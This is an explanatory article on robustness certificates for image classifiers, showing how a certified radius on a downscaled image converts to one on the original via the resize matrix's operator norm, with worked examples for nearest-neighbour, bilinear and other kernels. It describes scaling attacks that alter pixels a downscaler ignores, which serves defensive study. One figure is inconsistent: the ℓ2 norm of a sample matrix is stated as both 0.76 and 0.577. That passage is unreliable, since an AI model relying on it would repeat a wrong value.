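# What a robustness certificate on a downscaled image says about the original image

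## Resizing, norms and certificates: the background

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "wolf" or "sheep", to a picture. Most classifiers are neural networks, and a small, deliberately chosen change to a picture, often too faint for a person to notice, can make a network return the wrong label. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size can alter the label of a given picture. The proof applies to one particular array of numbers, which in most systems is a smaller copy of the picture the user submitted.

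The smaller copy exists because most networks accept only one input size. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) examined nine popular models and found that all of them had a fixed input size, such as 224 × 224 pixels for VGG, ResNet and GoogleNet and 299 × 299 for Inception. NVIDIA's sample self-driving models needed frames of 200 × 66 pixels, while the cameras NVIDIA recommended for them produced frames from 320 × 240 to 1928 × 1208. Software resizes the images to fit, often without explicit instruction from the programmer. The reduction can be large. *Protective Perturbations Must Survive the Resize* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) puts the photos people share at 10 to 30 megapixels and the working sizes of current AI image editors at 0.25 to 4 megapixels. *Certified Interface Aliases* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) notes that some newer systems process images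 at native resolution, but reports that most deployed vision-language pipelines still resize them.

The raw image is the image as submitted, with N values (pixels times colour channels). The resized image is the smaller one that the network receives, with n values. For a 224 × 224 colour image, n is 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528. The scale factor s is the raw side length divided by the resized side length. Resizing a 1120 × 1120 colour image to 224 × 224 gives s = 5, and N is about 3.76 million, 25 times n.

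### Perturbations and norms

A perturbation, written δ, is the list of differences between a changed image and the original, with one number per value. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so one step on the familiar 0-to-255 scale is about 0.004. Stating how large a perturbation is means reducing this list to a single number, and there are several ways to do so. Take a row of nine grey pixels in which the second pixel goes up by 0.3 and the fifth goes down by 0.4:

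δ = (0, 0.3, 0, 0, −0.4, 0, 0, 0, 0)

| Measure | How to compute it | Result for this δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ norm | the largest single change | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 norm | the square root of the sum of squared changes | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| ℓ1 norm | the sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 0.7 |
| ℓ0 count | the number of changed values | 2 |

The ℓ0 count is not a true norm, because doubling every change leaves it the same. In a colour image, the count depends on whether one counts values or pixels, since changing one pixel can alter three values.

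The choice of measure determines which changes count as small. A limit on the ℓ∞ norm lets every value change at once, but only slightly. A limit on the ℓ2 norm allows large changes to a few values or small changes to many. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 norm of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps or 1,000 pixels by 8. Spread evenly over all 150,528 values, the same norm changes each by only 1/388, about two thirds of one step. The ℓ0 measure counts how many values change, regardless of how much, which suits an attacker who can paint over a few pixels at will.

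### Certified radius

A certified radius r is a perturbation size, in a stated norm, below which the prediction provably stays the same. If a classifier labels the image x "sheep" with certified ℓ2 radius 0.5, it also labels as "sheep" every image whose difference from x has an ℓ2 norm below 0.5. These images form a ball around x. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Li, Xie and Li (2020), illustrates the ball for an image of two values, where it is a diamond for ℓ1, a circle for ℓ2 and a square for ℓ∞.

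A certified label may still be wrong, so researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 0.5 with a classifier whose ordinary accuracy was 67%. At radius 3.0, their certified accuracy was 12%.

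In principle, one could compute the largest possible radius exactly. For each competing label, one would find the point in the ball where the predicted label's lead in score is smallest and check that the lead is positive. Li and colleagues report that this problem is NP-complete, which in practice confines exact methods to small networks. Methods for larger networks compute a lower bound instead. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes the resulting certificate as sound but not complete, meaning that a "yes" guarantees a stable prediction within the ball, while a "no" leaves open whether a harmful change exists. A system can run this test on each incoming image and abstain when the answer is "no".

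*Robust Privacy* (2026) divides the methods into deterministic ones, such as bound propagation, and probabilistic ones that use randomized smoothing.

**Bound propagation** follows a range of inputs through the network, layer by layer. In its simplest form, it gives each input value an interval and computes an interval for every neuron. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, where a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, and each input may move by up to 0.1. The neuron's output starts at 0.6 and can move by at most 2 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies between 0.3 and 0.9. The next layer starts from that interval. If, at the end, the lowest possible score of the predicted label is above the highest possible score of every other label, the method has certified the image to ℓ∞ radius 0.1. The computed intervals can be wider than the true ranges, and the excess accumulates across layers. For example, two neurons that both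 copy a always differ by 0, but interval arithmetic treats them as independent and allows a difference of up to 0.2 in either direction. More refined versions track linear formulas instead of plain intervals, which takes more computation. In the benchmark of Li and colleagues, these deterministic methods scaled up to Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but not to the full dataset.

**Randomized smoothing** avoids looking inside the network. It adds random Gaussian noise of strength σ to the image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the label that comes up most often. Cohen and colleagues proved that if the top label comes up with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B, the prediction is constant within the ℓ2 radius

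r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 ≈ 0.64. The reasoning is that a perturbation only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, and one can work out the worst classifier consistent with the observed probabilities: it has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Nothing in the proof depends on the network's architecture, which is why the method works with large networks. The price is many runs of the network per image, because the probabilities have to come from sampling, and a small chance, fixed in advance, that the certificate is wrong.

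### Where the certificate starts

Li and colleagues define the classifier's input as a vector of n numbers between 0 and 1, and the certificate covers a ball around that vector. The proof does not cover any processing before that point. The certificate applies to the array on which the initial intervals are set in bound propagation, or to which the noise is added in smoothing. In most published work on image classifiers, that array is the resized image.

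Researchers can choose which image counts as the model's input. The age-estimation experiment in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses a pretrained model that expects faces of 384 × 384 pixels, but adds the noise to 64 × 64 versions and then enlarges the noisy images. The certified radii therefore hold for the 64 × 64 images, and the enlargement counts as part of the model. The raw image could be treated as the input in the same way, but this would change both the noise and the computation required.

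### Resizing as a matrix

ONNX's *Resize*, which defines the operation in a common exchange format for neural networks, describes each value in the resized image as a weighted average of neighbouring values in the raw image. The weights depend on the two image sizes and the resizing method, not on the picture's content, so resizing is linear. If R is the matrix of weights, then R(x + δ) = Rx + Rδ for any raw image x and perturbation δ, so the perturbation changes the resized image by Rδ.

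Imaging libraries do not compute this in one step. They first resize each row horizontally and then resize each column vertically. Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, write the two steps as a product of three matrices:

output = L · image · R′

Two matrices resize one colour channel of a raw image from H rows and W columns to h rows and w columns. L has h rows and H columns and resizes the image vertically. R′ has W rows and w columns and resizes it horizontally. The weight of the raw pixel in row k and column l within the output pixel in row i and column j is L(i, k) × R′(l, j).

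We can write resizing as a single matrix by stacking the pixels of the raw image row after row into one long column, and doing the same with the output. This resize matrix R has one row per output pixel and one column per raw pixel, and its entries are the products L(i, k) × R′(l, j). A colour image needs three copies of R, one per channel, because each channel is resized separately. Storing R in full would be wasteful. For a single channel resized from 1120 × 1120 to 224 × 224 pixels, it has about 63 billion entries, nearly all of them zero, while L and R′ together have about half a million. R is useful in proofs because a single matrix lets us analyse how much resizing can enlarge or shrink a perturbation.

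The matrix R describes resizing before rounding. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that resizing is exactly linear in the libraries used by the systems they studied, except for the final rounding to whole numbers. The resized values of 8-bit images can therefore deviate slightly from Rx.

### Kernels

The kernel determines which raw pixels contribute to an output pixel and with what weights. For each output pixel, the software centres the kernel on the corresponding position in the raw image.

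The nearest-neighbour kernel copies the closest pixel. The box kernel, which many libraries call "area", averages all pixels in a window equally. The bilinear kernel's weights fall in a straight line with distance from the centre. The bicubic kernel is a smooth cubic curve that dips below zero away from the centre, and the Lanczos kernel is a damped wave that also has negative parts. Because of these negative weights, bicubic and Lanczos resizing can produce values outside the original range. The documentation of PyTorch's resizing function, *torch.nn.functional.interpolate*, warns about this for bicubic.

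The width of the kernel matters as much as its shape. Standard signal processing requires a kernel to widen in proportion to the scale factor, so that every raw pixel contributes to the output. A kernel that does this is antialiased. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that many common implementations keep the width fixed instead. When they shrank a picture of a circle by a factor of 8, the fixed-width results resembled plain nearest-neighbour sampling. Quiring and colleagues read the source code of three libraries and recorded these widths, in raw pixels per axis:

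| Kernel | OpenCV 4.1 | TensorFlow 1.14 | Pillow 6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 2 | 2s |
| Bicubic | 4 | 4 | 4s |
| Lanczos | 8 | not offered | 6s |
| Box (area) | s | s | s |

"Bilinear" can thus refer to two different matrices. The plain bilinear kernel is two pixels wide per axis at every scale factor, while Pillow's widens with s. PyTorch's resizing function can produce either one. Antialiasing is off by default, and turning it on makes downscaled results match Pillow's under the usual pixel alignment. ONNX also leaves antialiasing off by default. Knowing what a certificate covers therefore requires knowing the library and its settings as well as the name of the kernel.

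### From nine pixels to three

Take a row of nine grey pixels and resize it to three with plain bilinear weights, so that s = 3. Under the half-pixel convention, the default in ONNX, output pixel j (counting from 0) has its centre at raw position (j + 0.5) × 3 − 0.5. This gives positions 1, 4 and 7, which are pixels 2, 5 and 8 when one counts from 1. The bilinear weight is 1 at the centre and reaches 0 one pixel away. Each centre falls exactly on a pixel, so that pixel gets the whole weight and its neighbours get none. The resize matrix is:

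```
pixel   1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9

R  =  [ 0  1  0  0  0  0  0  0  0 ]
      [ 0  0  0  0  1  0  0  0  0 ]
      [ 0  0  0  0  0  0  0  1  0 ]
```

The pixels used depend on the alignment convention. Quiring and colleagues draw a nine-pixel row with a different alignment, in which the bilinear kernel uses pixels 3, 4 and 7.

If the raw row is (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9), the resized row is (0.2, 0.5, 0.8). Raising pixel 5 from 0.5 to 0.6 changes the resized row to (0.2, 0.6, 0.8), and the perturbation has size 0.1 both before and after resizing in the ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms. Raising pixel 4 from 0.4 to 1.0 instead is a change six times as large, but the resized row stays at (0.2, 0.5, 0.8), so the network cannot respond to it. Pixels 1, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9 can take any values without affecting the resized row. Someone who controls only pixels 2, 5 and 8 therefore controls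 everything the network receives, and scaling attacks, which hide one image inside another, rely on this.

Kernels with more weights also have invisible changes, although these are harder to find. Cakiroglu and colleagues proved that every downscaler with whole-number weights maps some nonzero perturbation to zero. For bicubic halving, one such perturbation changes four neighbouring columns of pixels by 1, −3, 3 and −1 steps.

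Suppose bound propagation or smoothing has certified the resized row (0.2, 0.5, 0.8) to radius r. If only one raw pixel changes, pixel 4 can take any value without affecting the label, but pixel 5 is certified only for changes smaller than r. An attacker can change all nine pixels together, and with another kernel all nine may affect the resized row. Converting r into a raw radius, a certified radius on the raw image, therefore takes a rule that holds for any resize matrix and any norm.

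## The rule that converts a radius on the resized image into one on the raw image

Let f be the classifier that receives the resized image, and let F be the whole system, so that F(x) = f(Rx) for a raw image x. Suppose that f provably returns the same label for every image closer to Rx than r, in some norm. Two statements about the raw image follow:

1. F(x + δ) = F(x) for every raw perturbation δ with ‖Rδ‖ < r.
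2. F(x + δ) = F(x) for every raw perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < r/‖R‖.

A certificate of radius r on the resized image Rx guarantees that the label cannot change within distance r of Rx. Resizing is linear, so adding a perturbation δ to the raw image x gives the network Rx + Rδ, and the label cannot change if ‖Rδ‖ < r. The operator norm ‖R‖ is the largest value of ‖Rδ‖/‖δ‖, so ‖Rδ‖ ≤ ‖R‖ · ‖δ‖. If ‖δ‖ < r/‖R‖, then ‖Rδ‖ < r, so the raw radius is r/‖R‖. The conversion involves no sampling, so if a smoothing certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the raw radius has the same chance of being wrong.

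The argument works for any step before the certified array. Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, split a network in two, added noise between the parts, and divided the resulting radius by L, the largest factor by which the first part can increase the distance between two inputs. (Their theorem assigns L to the second part, but the proof uses the first.) For a matrix, L is the operator norm. Zeng, Su and Huang built the first part from layers that preserve distances exactly, so their L is 1. A downscaler cannot preserve distances, because it maps some nonzero perturbations to zero.

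Standardising the colours is another such step. Cohen and colleagues divided the three ImageNet colour channels by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. Dividing by 0.224 multiplies a change by about 4.5, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 on the standardised image would guarantee a radius of only 0.224 on the image before standardisation. They avoided this conversion by adding the noise before standardising.

The rule needs an allowance for rounding if the library rounds the resized image to whole grey levels. Each value can then be off by half a level both before and after the perturbation, so the difference between the two resized images can deviate from Rδ by up to one level per value. In the ℓ∞ norm, this takes at most 1/255 off the radius. In the ℓ2 norm, the worst case over 150,528 values is √150,528/255 ≈ 1.52, which is larger than a radius of 1. The rule is exact if the system resizes in floating point and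 certifies the unrounded result. Clipping values to the range from 0 to 1 needs no allowance, since it never moves two values further apart.

### Why no larger ball follows

Without further information about f, the raw radius r/‖R‖ is the best possible. Some unit vector v satisfies ‖Rv‖ = ‖R‖, so moving the raw image a distance r/‖R‖ along v moves the resized image by exactly r, to the edge of the certified ball. A classifier that returns "sheep" inside the ball and "wolf" everywhere else is consistent with the certificate, and its label changes at that point, which every larger raw ball contains. The one exception is that if moving along v would push pixel values below 0 or above 1, no valid image lies there, and a somewhat larger ball may be safe for that particular picture.

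The network's true raw radius can still be larger, partly because r is itself only a lower bound. Cohen and colleagues constructed an extreme case in which the input is a single number. Their classifier returns label 1 everywhere except on an interval around zero that contains slightly less than half of the noise. After smoothing, the label is 1 at every input, so the true radius is infinite. But label 1 has only a narrow majority at zero, so the radius that the smoothing formula certifies there can be arbitrarily close to zero.

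The other reason is that the network may be most sensitive in a direction that R hardly stretches. Take a made-up matrix that turns five grey pixels into two. The first output copies pixel 1, and the second averages pixels 2 to 5:

```
R  =  [ 1   0     0     0     0    ]
      [ 0   0.25  0.25  0.25  0.25 ]
```

Consider a resize whose first output copies one raw pixel and whose second output averages four others. Its ℓ2 operator norm is 1, because of the copied pixel. Suppose the classifier returns "sheep" whenever the second output is above 0.4, and that this output is now 0.6. The ℓ2 radius on the resized image is exactly 0.2, and dividing by the norm gives a raw radius of 0.2. But the smallest raw change that reaches the threshold lowers each of the four averaged pixels by 0.2, which is an ℓ2 change of 0.4. If the classifier used the first output instead, with the same threshold and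 value, the true raw radius would be 0.2. The resized radius is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only that radius and the norm cannot guarantee a raw radius above 0.2 in either.

Analysing the resizing and the network together can recover some of this loss. In *REaaS*, Qu, Jia and Gong (2023) start with a certified radius on the features that an encoder network extracts from an image. They define the image's radius as the largest perturbation size guaranteed to move the features by less than the certified radius. For a single matrix, the rule above gives the image's radius, which is the same for every image. For a neural network, it depends on the image, and they compute a lower bound by binary search. They also note that bilinear rescaling is a linear layer that can be placed in front of the encoder, so that the search covers both.

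### The full set of covered perturbations

The certificate covers the whole set {δ : ‖Rδ‖ < r}, as given in the first statement of the rule. This set contains the ball of radius r/‖R‖ and is much larger.

In *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) worked out the shape of this set for a related system. They projected each image onto its principal components, the directions in which the training images vary most, and smoothed the classifier in that smaller space. The covered set is a cylinder, formed by extending a ball in the directions the projection keeps without limit along the directions it discards. They argue that the approach of Zeng and colleagues, which relies only on a bound on stretching, gives a very conservative estimate of the covered set.

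Resizing also produces a cylinder. In the ℓ2 norm its cross-section is an ellipsoid, because R stretches different directions by different factors. The half-width along each axis is r divided by the corresponding singular value of R, so the shortest half-width is r/‖R‖₂. If no row of R is a linear combination of the others, R sends N − n independent directions to zero. That is 8 of every 9 directions at s = 3, where N = 9n, and 24 of every 25 at s = 5. For a 672 × 672 colour image resized to 224 × 224, R sends 1,204,224 of the 1,354,752 directions to zero.

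In directions that the resize ignores, only the pixel limits restrict the attacker. Suppose a uniform mid-grey raw image of 672 × 672 pixels is resized with the plain bilinear kernel, which at s = 3 uses one pixel in nine. The attacker can turn all the unused pixels black or white without altering the resized image. Over three colour channels, the ℓ2 size of this change is 0.5 × √1,204,224 ≈ 549. If r = 1, the rule gives a radius of 1 on the raw image.

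The certificate is correct for all these images, but it guarantees only that the system's label stays the same. If the pixels that resizing ignores show a wolf and the pixels it uses show a sheep, a person sees a wolf, but the system is still guaranteed to answer "sheep".

Box averaging also ignores 8 of every 9 directions at s = 3, but different ones, and which directions R ignores matters as much as how many. Any perturbation whose changes add up to zero within each 3 × 3 block leaves the network's input unchanged. In a mid-grey block, for example, four pixels can turn white and four black while the average stays at 0.5. This creates a fine black-and-white texture that still looks grey from far enough away.

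To test whether discarding directions protects against real attacks, Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an ordinary network, trained on noisy images, using only perturbations in the directions of low variance. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 photographs, these directions held the last 1% of the variance. The attacks needed an ℓ∞ limit roughly four times as large to succeed about as often as unrestricted ones, and random noise of equal size was much less effective. A classifier that first discards these directions is immune to such attacks by construction. The immunity is desirable here because people could still easily recognise the pictures at the largest perturbations the paper displays, 32 grey levels. Changes to the pixels that a downscaler skips are not guaranteed to leave a picture recognisable.

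They also compared the volumes of the certified regions. An infinite cylinder has infinite volume, so they counted only the part inside the cube of valid images. On CIFAR-10, the median certified volume was at least 10⁻³¹⁷⁵, compared with 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ for ordinary smoothing, while accuracy fell from 87.8% to 85.8%. Spread over the 3,072 values of an image, the difference of 1,202 orders of magnitude is equivalent to stretching the region by a factor of about 2.5 along each axis.

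For a particular pair of raw images, one can check the first statement directly by resizing both and comparing the distance between the results with r. This requires none of the geometry above, including the operator norm.

A classifier can also work on small images without ignoring any raw pixel. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) divides the pixels of an image between two smaller images, smooths a classifier on each, and adds up the two sets of label probabilities. Radii of r₁ and r₂ on the two halves give an ℓ2 radius of (r₁ + r₂)/√2 on the original image. To change the combined label, the ℓ2 sizes of the perturbations on the two halves must add up to at least r₁ + r₂, and the whole perturbation is smallest when those sizes are equal. Every pixel belongs to one of the halves, so the set of perturbations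 this argument covers is bounded in every direction.

### Computing the norms

Each operator norm has its own formula. As an example, take another made-up matrix, which turns four grey pixels into two:

```
R  =  [ 0.5  0.5   0    0    ]
      [ 0    0.25  0.5  0.25 ]
```

| Operator norm | How to compute it | Result for this R |
|---|---|---|
| ‖R‖∞ | largest row sum, ignoring signs | 1 |
| ‖R‖₁ | largest column sum, ignoring signs | 0.75 |
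| ‖R‖₂ | largest singular value | 0.76 |

The ℓ∞ formula holds because output i can change by at most the sum of |R(i, j)| over all raw pixels j, times the largest change to any one pixel. Changing every pixel by that amount, with signs matching the weights in row i, reaches this limit. For ℓ1, changing one raw pixel by 1 changes the outputs by the entries of that pixel's column. Any other perturbation combines such single-pixel changes, so none of the same ℓ1 size can change the output more than changing the pixel whose column has the largest absolute sum. The ℓ2 norm, the square root of the largest eigenvalue of RRᵀ, is 0.577 here.

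The first two norms limit the third:

‖R‖₂² ≤ ‖R‖₁ · ‖R‖∞

To prove this, let λ = ‖R‖₂². There is a nonzero vector v with RᵀRv = λv. Taking the ℓ∞ norm of both sides gives λ‖v‖∞ ≤ ‖Rᵀ‖∞ · ‖R‖∞ · ‖v‖∞. The rows of Rᵀ are the columns of R, so ‖Rᵀ‖∞ = ‖R‖₁, and dividing by ‖v‖∞ gives ‖R‖₂² ≤ ‖R‖₁ · ‖R‖∞. In the example, the bound on ‖R‖₂ is √0.75 ≈ 0.87, compared with a true norm of 0.76. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 on the resized image therefore becomes a sound raw radius of 0.66 with the true norm or 0.58 with the bound.

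We can compute the norms of the resize matrix R without building it in full, because it is made up of a vertical matrix L and a horizontal matrix R′. This gives ‖R‖₂ = ‖L‖₂ · ‖R′‖₂. ‖R‖∞ is the largest absolute row sum of L times the largest absolute column sum of R′, and ‖R‖₁ is the largest absolute column sum of L times the largest absolute row sum of R′. The three colour channels don't change these norms, because they share the same weights and do not mix.

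The power method, which Qu and colleagues use while training their encoder, estimates a matrix's largest singular value by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimate approaches the true value from below. That is good enough for training, but in a certificate, underestimating ‖R‖₂ makes the raw radius too large. The product bound is safe to use because it never underestimates ‖R‖₂.

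When several linear steps follow one another, the product of their operator norms is also an upper bound on the operator norm of the combined steps. The bound may be loose, because different steps may stretch different directions most.

### When a radius carries over unchanged

Resizing normally preserves flat colours, so the weights in each row of R add up to 1. If none of them is negative, their absolute values also add up to 1, so ‖R‖∞ = 1 and resizing cannot increase a perturbation's ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ radius on the resized image therefore holds unchanged on the raw image. Guo and colleagues proved the same inequality for the opposite purpose, to find the limits of a perturbation that an owner adds to protect a photo. They also showed that with the box kernel and a whole-number scale factor, one can undo the shrinking of a perturbation by copying each of its values across a block of raw pixels.

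An ℓ∞ radius r on the resized image becomes r/‖R‖∞ on the raw image, where R is the resizing matrix. Brightening every raw pixel by the same amount brightens every resized pixel by that amount, so ‖R‖∞ is at least 1 and the converted radius never exceeds r. Negative weights make ‖R‖∞ larger. For example, the row (−0.1, 0.6, 0.6, −0.1) sums to 1, but its absolute values sum to 1.4, which would reduce the radius to 0.71r.

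Bounding the ℓ2 norm also requires a limit on the column sums of R. In downscaling, neighbouring output centres are s ≥ 1 raw pixels apart along each axis. With the plain bilinear kernel, a raw pixel at distance d from one centre has weight 1 − d there. It is at least s − d from the centre on the other side, so its weight there is at most 1 − (s − d), or zero if that is negative. The two weights add up to at most 1 because s ≥ 1. With an antialiased bilinear or box kernel, a raw pixel's total weight per axis is close to 1/s. So ‖R‖₁ ≤ 1, and the product bound gives ‖R‖₂ ≤ 1. For downscaling with these kernels, a certified ℓ2 radius r is therefore also a sound ℓ2 radius on the raw image, and the same holds for ℓ1 radii.

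Doubling an image's side length by copying each pixel into a 2 × 2 block gives ‖R‖₁ = 4 and ‖R‖₂ = 2, so a certified ℓ2 radius on the raw image is half the radius on the enlarged one.

The rule gives a raw ℓ2 radius between r and s · r. Brightening all N raw values by ε is a perturbation with ℓ2 norm ε√N, and resizing turns it into one with norm ε√n. ‖R‖₂ is therefore at least √(n/N) = 1/s, which limits the raw radius r/‖R‖₂ to s · r. Averaging 2 × 2 blocks reaches this limit, 2r. Cohen and colleagues arrived at the same factor of 2 differently, by using noise of twice the strength on the larger image.

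### From an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius

Smoothing with Gaussian noise produces an ℓ2 radius r, but many attacks have an ℓ∞ limit. The order of the conversions matters, and here the ℓ∞ limit is carried through the resize before it is converted to ℓ2. If no raw value changes by more than ε, and the resize weights are non-negative and sum to 1, then no resized value changes by more than ε either. The resized image has n values, so ‖Rδ‖₂ ≤ ε√n, and the certificate holds for every ε below r/√n.

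A less careful calculation first carries r over to the raw image as an ℓ2 radius and then divides by the square root of the number of raw values. This gives r/√N, which is also sound but s times smaller. For r = 1, s = 3 and n = 150,528:

- r/√n = 1/388 ≈ 0.0026, or 0.66 grey levels out of 255
- r/√N = 1/1164 ≈ 0.00086, or 0.22 grey levels

The second figure counts changes to all N raw values at full size, although only n numbers reach the network. The ball alone cannot give a better bound than r/√n, because raising every raw value by ε moves the resized image by exactly ε√n.

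Even the better figure, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.66 grey levels, covers no altered 8-bit image, because the smallest possible change to an 8-bit value is one level. To cover a change of one level in every value, r has to exceed √n/255 ≈ 1.52. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 29% on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 with σ = 0.5.

Choosing a different kind of noise helps little. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that if noise guarantees a given ℓ∞ radius for every possible network, its variance must grow in proportion to d, the number of values that receive the noise, for at least 99% of those values. When the noise is added after resizing, d equals n. The paper concludes that dividing a Gaussian ℓ2 radius by √d is almost the best that random smoothing can do. This limit applies to guarantees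 that hold for every network, so a certificate that uses knowledge of a particular network could still do better.

An ℓ∞ radius r on the resized image converts to an ℓ2 radius on the raw image when it is divided by the ℓ2 length of the longest row of resizing weights. This follows from a lemma in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022), which shows that a change δ to the raw image changes each resized pixel by at most ‖δ‖₂ times the ℓ2 length of that pixel's row of weights. If every row copies one pixel, each row has length 1 and the raw radius is r. If every row averages nine pixels equally, each has length 1/3 and the raw radius is 3r.

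### Three ways to call a change small

"Small" can refer to a perturbation's total ℓ2 norm, its ℓ2 norm per value (the total divided by the square root of the number of values), or its largest change to any single value. The table below compares three perturbations, two of a 672 × 672 colour image and one of a 224 × 224 colour image. The last two columns are in grey levels.

| Change | Total ℓ2 | ℓ2 per value | Largest change |
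|---|---|---|---|
| One value of the 672 × 672 image, by 200 levels | 0.78 | 0.17 | 200 |
| Every value of the 672 × 672 image, by 1 level | 4.56 | 1 | 1 |
| Every value of the 224 × 224 image, by 2 levels | 3.04 | 2 | 2 |

Of the three changes, altering every value of the larger image by one level is the largest in total, the second largest per value, and the smallest when measured by the largest change to any single value.

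Resizing also affects the measures differently. When an attacker brightens the whole 672 × 672 image by one level, resizing it to 224 × 224 cuts the total from 4.56 to 1.52 and leaves the other two measures at one level. If the attacker instead brightens only the pixels that plain bilinear resizing uses, the total stays at 1.52 and the largest change stays at one level, but the size per value rises from a third of a level to a full level because the average no longer includes the unchanged pixels.

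Whether a radius "carries over unchanged" therefore depends on whether it is measured in total or per value. An ℓ2 radius of 1 on the resized image is 0.66 levels per value. If s = 3 and ‖R‖₂ = 1, the raw radius is also 1 in total, but only 0.22 levels per value. If s = 3 and ‖R‖₂ = 1/3, the raw radius is 3 in total and still 0.66 levels per value.

The same difficulty arises when comparing models with different input sizes. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust classifiers, applies one ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 to all ImageNet models, whatever their input size, on the grounds that the limit applies to each value separately. That argument doesn't work for the ℓ2 norm, which combines all the values. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed ℓ2 radius may seem less impressive for a 224 × 224 image than for a 56 × 56 one, but argue that larger images remain recognisable under stronger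 noise, which allows larger radii. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) reports that, at a fixed noise level, certified ℓ2 radii tend to grow with resolution across copies of one dataset that differ only in scale, but reports no substantial increase between CIFAR-10 and the much larger images of ImageNet.

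## Resizing that reads only a few pixels: nearest-neighbour and plain bilinear

We can work out the operator norm by hand for kernels that skip pixels. By default, PyTorch's interpolation function uses nearest-neighbour, and TensorFlow's image-resizing function uses bilinear without antialiasing. *From JPEG to CUDA Batch* (2026), which compares the speed of software that prepares images for networks, explicitly disabled antialiasing in its bilinear tests of TorchVision and of DALI, NVIDIA's image-loading library.

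### Nearest-neighbour

Nearest-neighbour downscaling copies one raw pixel to each output pixel, so every row of R contains a single 1. Neighbouring outputs sample positions at least one raw pixel apart, so no two outputs copy the same pixel and no column contains more than one 1. The largest row and column sums are both 1, so ‖R‖₂ is at most 1 by the product bound. It is exactly 1 because changing one copied pixel by 0.1 changes the resized image by 0.1. The raw radius is therefore r in the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, whether the raw image is 300 or 4,000 pixels wide.

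This conversion loses nothing. Suppose that adding η to the resized image changes the label. An attacker can write η onto the raw pixels that the kernel copies and leave all the others alone:

δ = Rᵀη

In the row of nine pixels from the first section, where the outputs copy pixels 2, 5 and 8, η = (0, 0.1, −0.2) becomes δ = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.1, 0, 0, −0.2, 0). The two have the same size in every norm, and resizing δ gives back η. The altered raw image also stays within the pixel limits, since each altered pixel takes a value that already appears in the altered resized image. So for every network, the smallest perturbation that changes the label is the same size on the raw image as on the resized one.

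### Plain bilinear at whole-number scale factors

With half-pixel centres, output j sits at raw position (j + 0.5)s − 0.5, which equals js + (s − 1)/2. If s is odd, this is a whole number, so plain bilinear copies the raw pixel at that position and has the same matrix as nearest-neighbour with the same centres. If s is even, the position lies halfway between two raw pixels, and each gets weight 1/2. Over both axes, each output pixel is then the mean of four raw pixels.

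Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, measured these weights by resizing a 100 × 100 image to 5 × 5 with one raw pixel switched on at a time and recording the brightness of one output pixel. With antialiasing off and an even scale factor of 20, only four of the 10,000 raw pixels had any effect, and each contributed a quarter of its intensity.

When s is even, each raw pixel contributes to at most one output, so the largest column sum of R is 1/4. Each row of R has squared length 4 × (1/4)² = 1/4 and no two rows overlap, so RRᵀ = I/4 and ‖R‖₂ = 1/2.

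| Kernel | ‖R‖₁ | ‖R‖₂ | ‖R‖∞ | Raw radius in ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour, any s ≥ 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | r, r, r |
| Plain bilinear, odd s | 1 | 1 | 1 | r, r, r |
| Plain bilinear, even s | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 4r, 2r, r |

For a colour image resized to 224 × 224 with plain bilinear weights and certified there to an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, this gives:

| Raw side | s | Raw pixels used | Raw ℓ2 radius | Radius per value, in grey levels |
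|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 2 | all | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 672 | 3 | 1 in 9 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
| 896 | 4 | 1 in 4 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 1120 | 5 | 1 in 25 | 0.5 | 0.07 |

The 1120 × 1120 image has 6.25 times as many pixels as the 448 × 448 image but half the radius. A larger original has more pixels, but the kernel still uses only one or four of them per output pixel, and the attacker can ignore the rest. The kernel uses the same number of pixels from the 896 × 896 image as from the 448 × 448 image, with the same weights, so the radius is the same.

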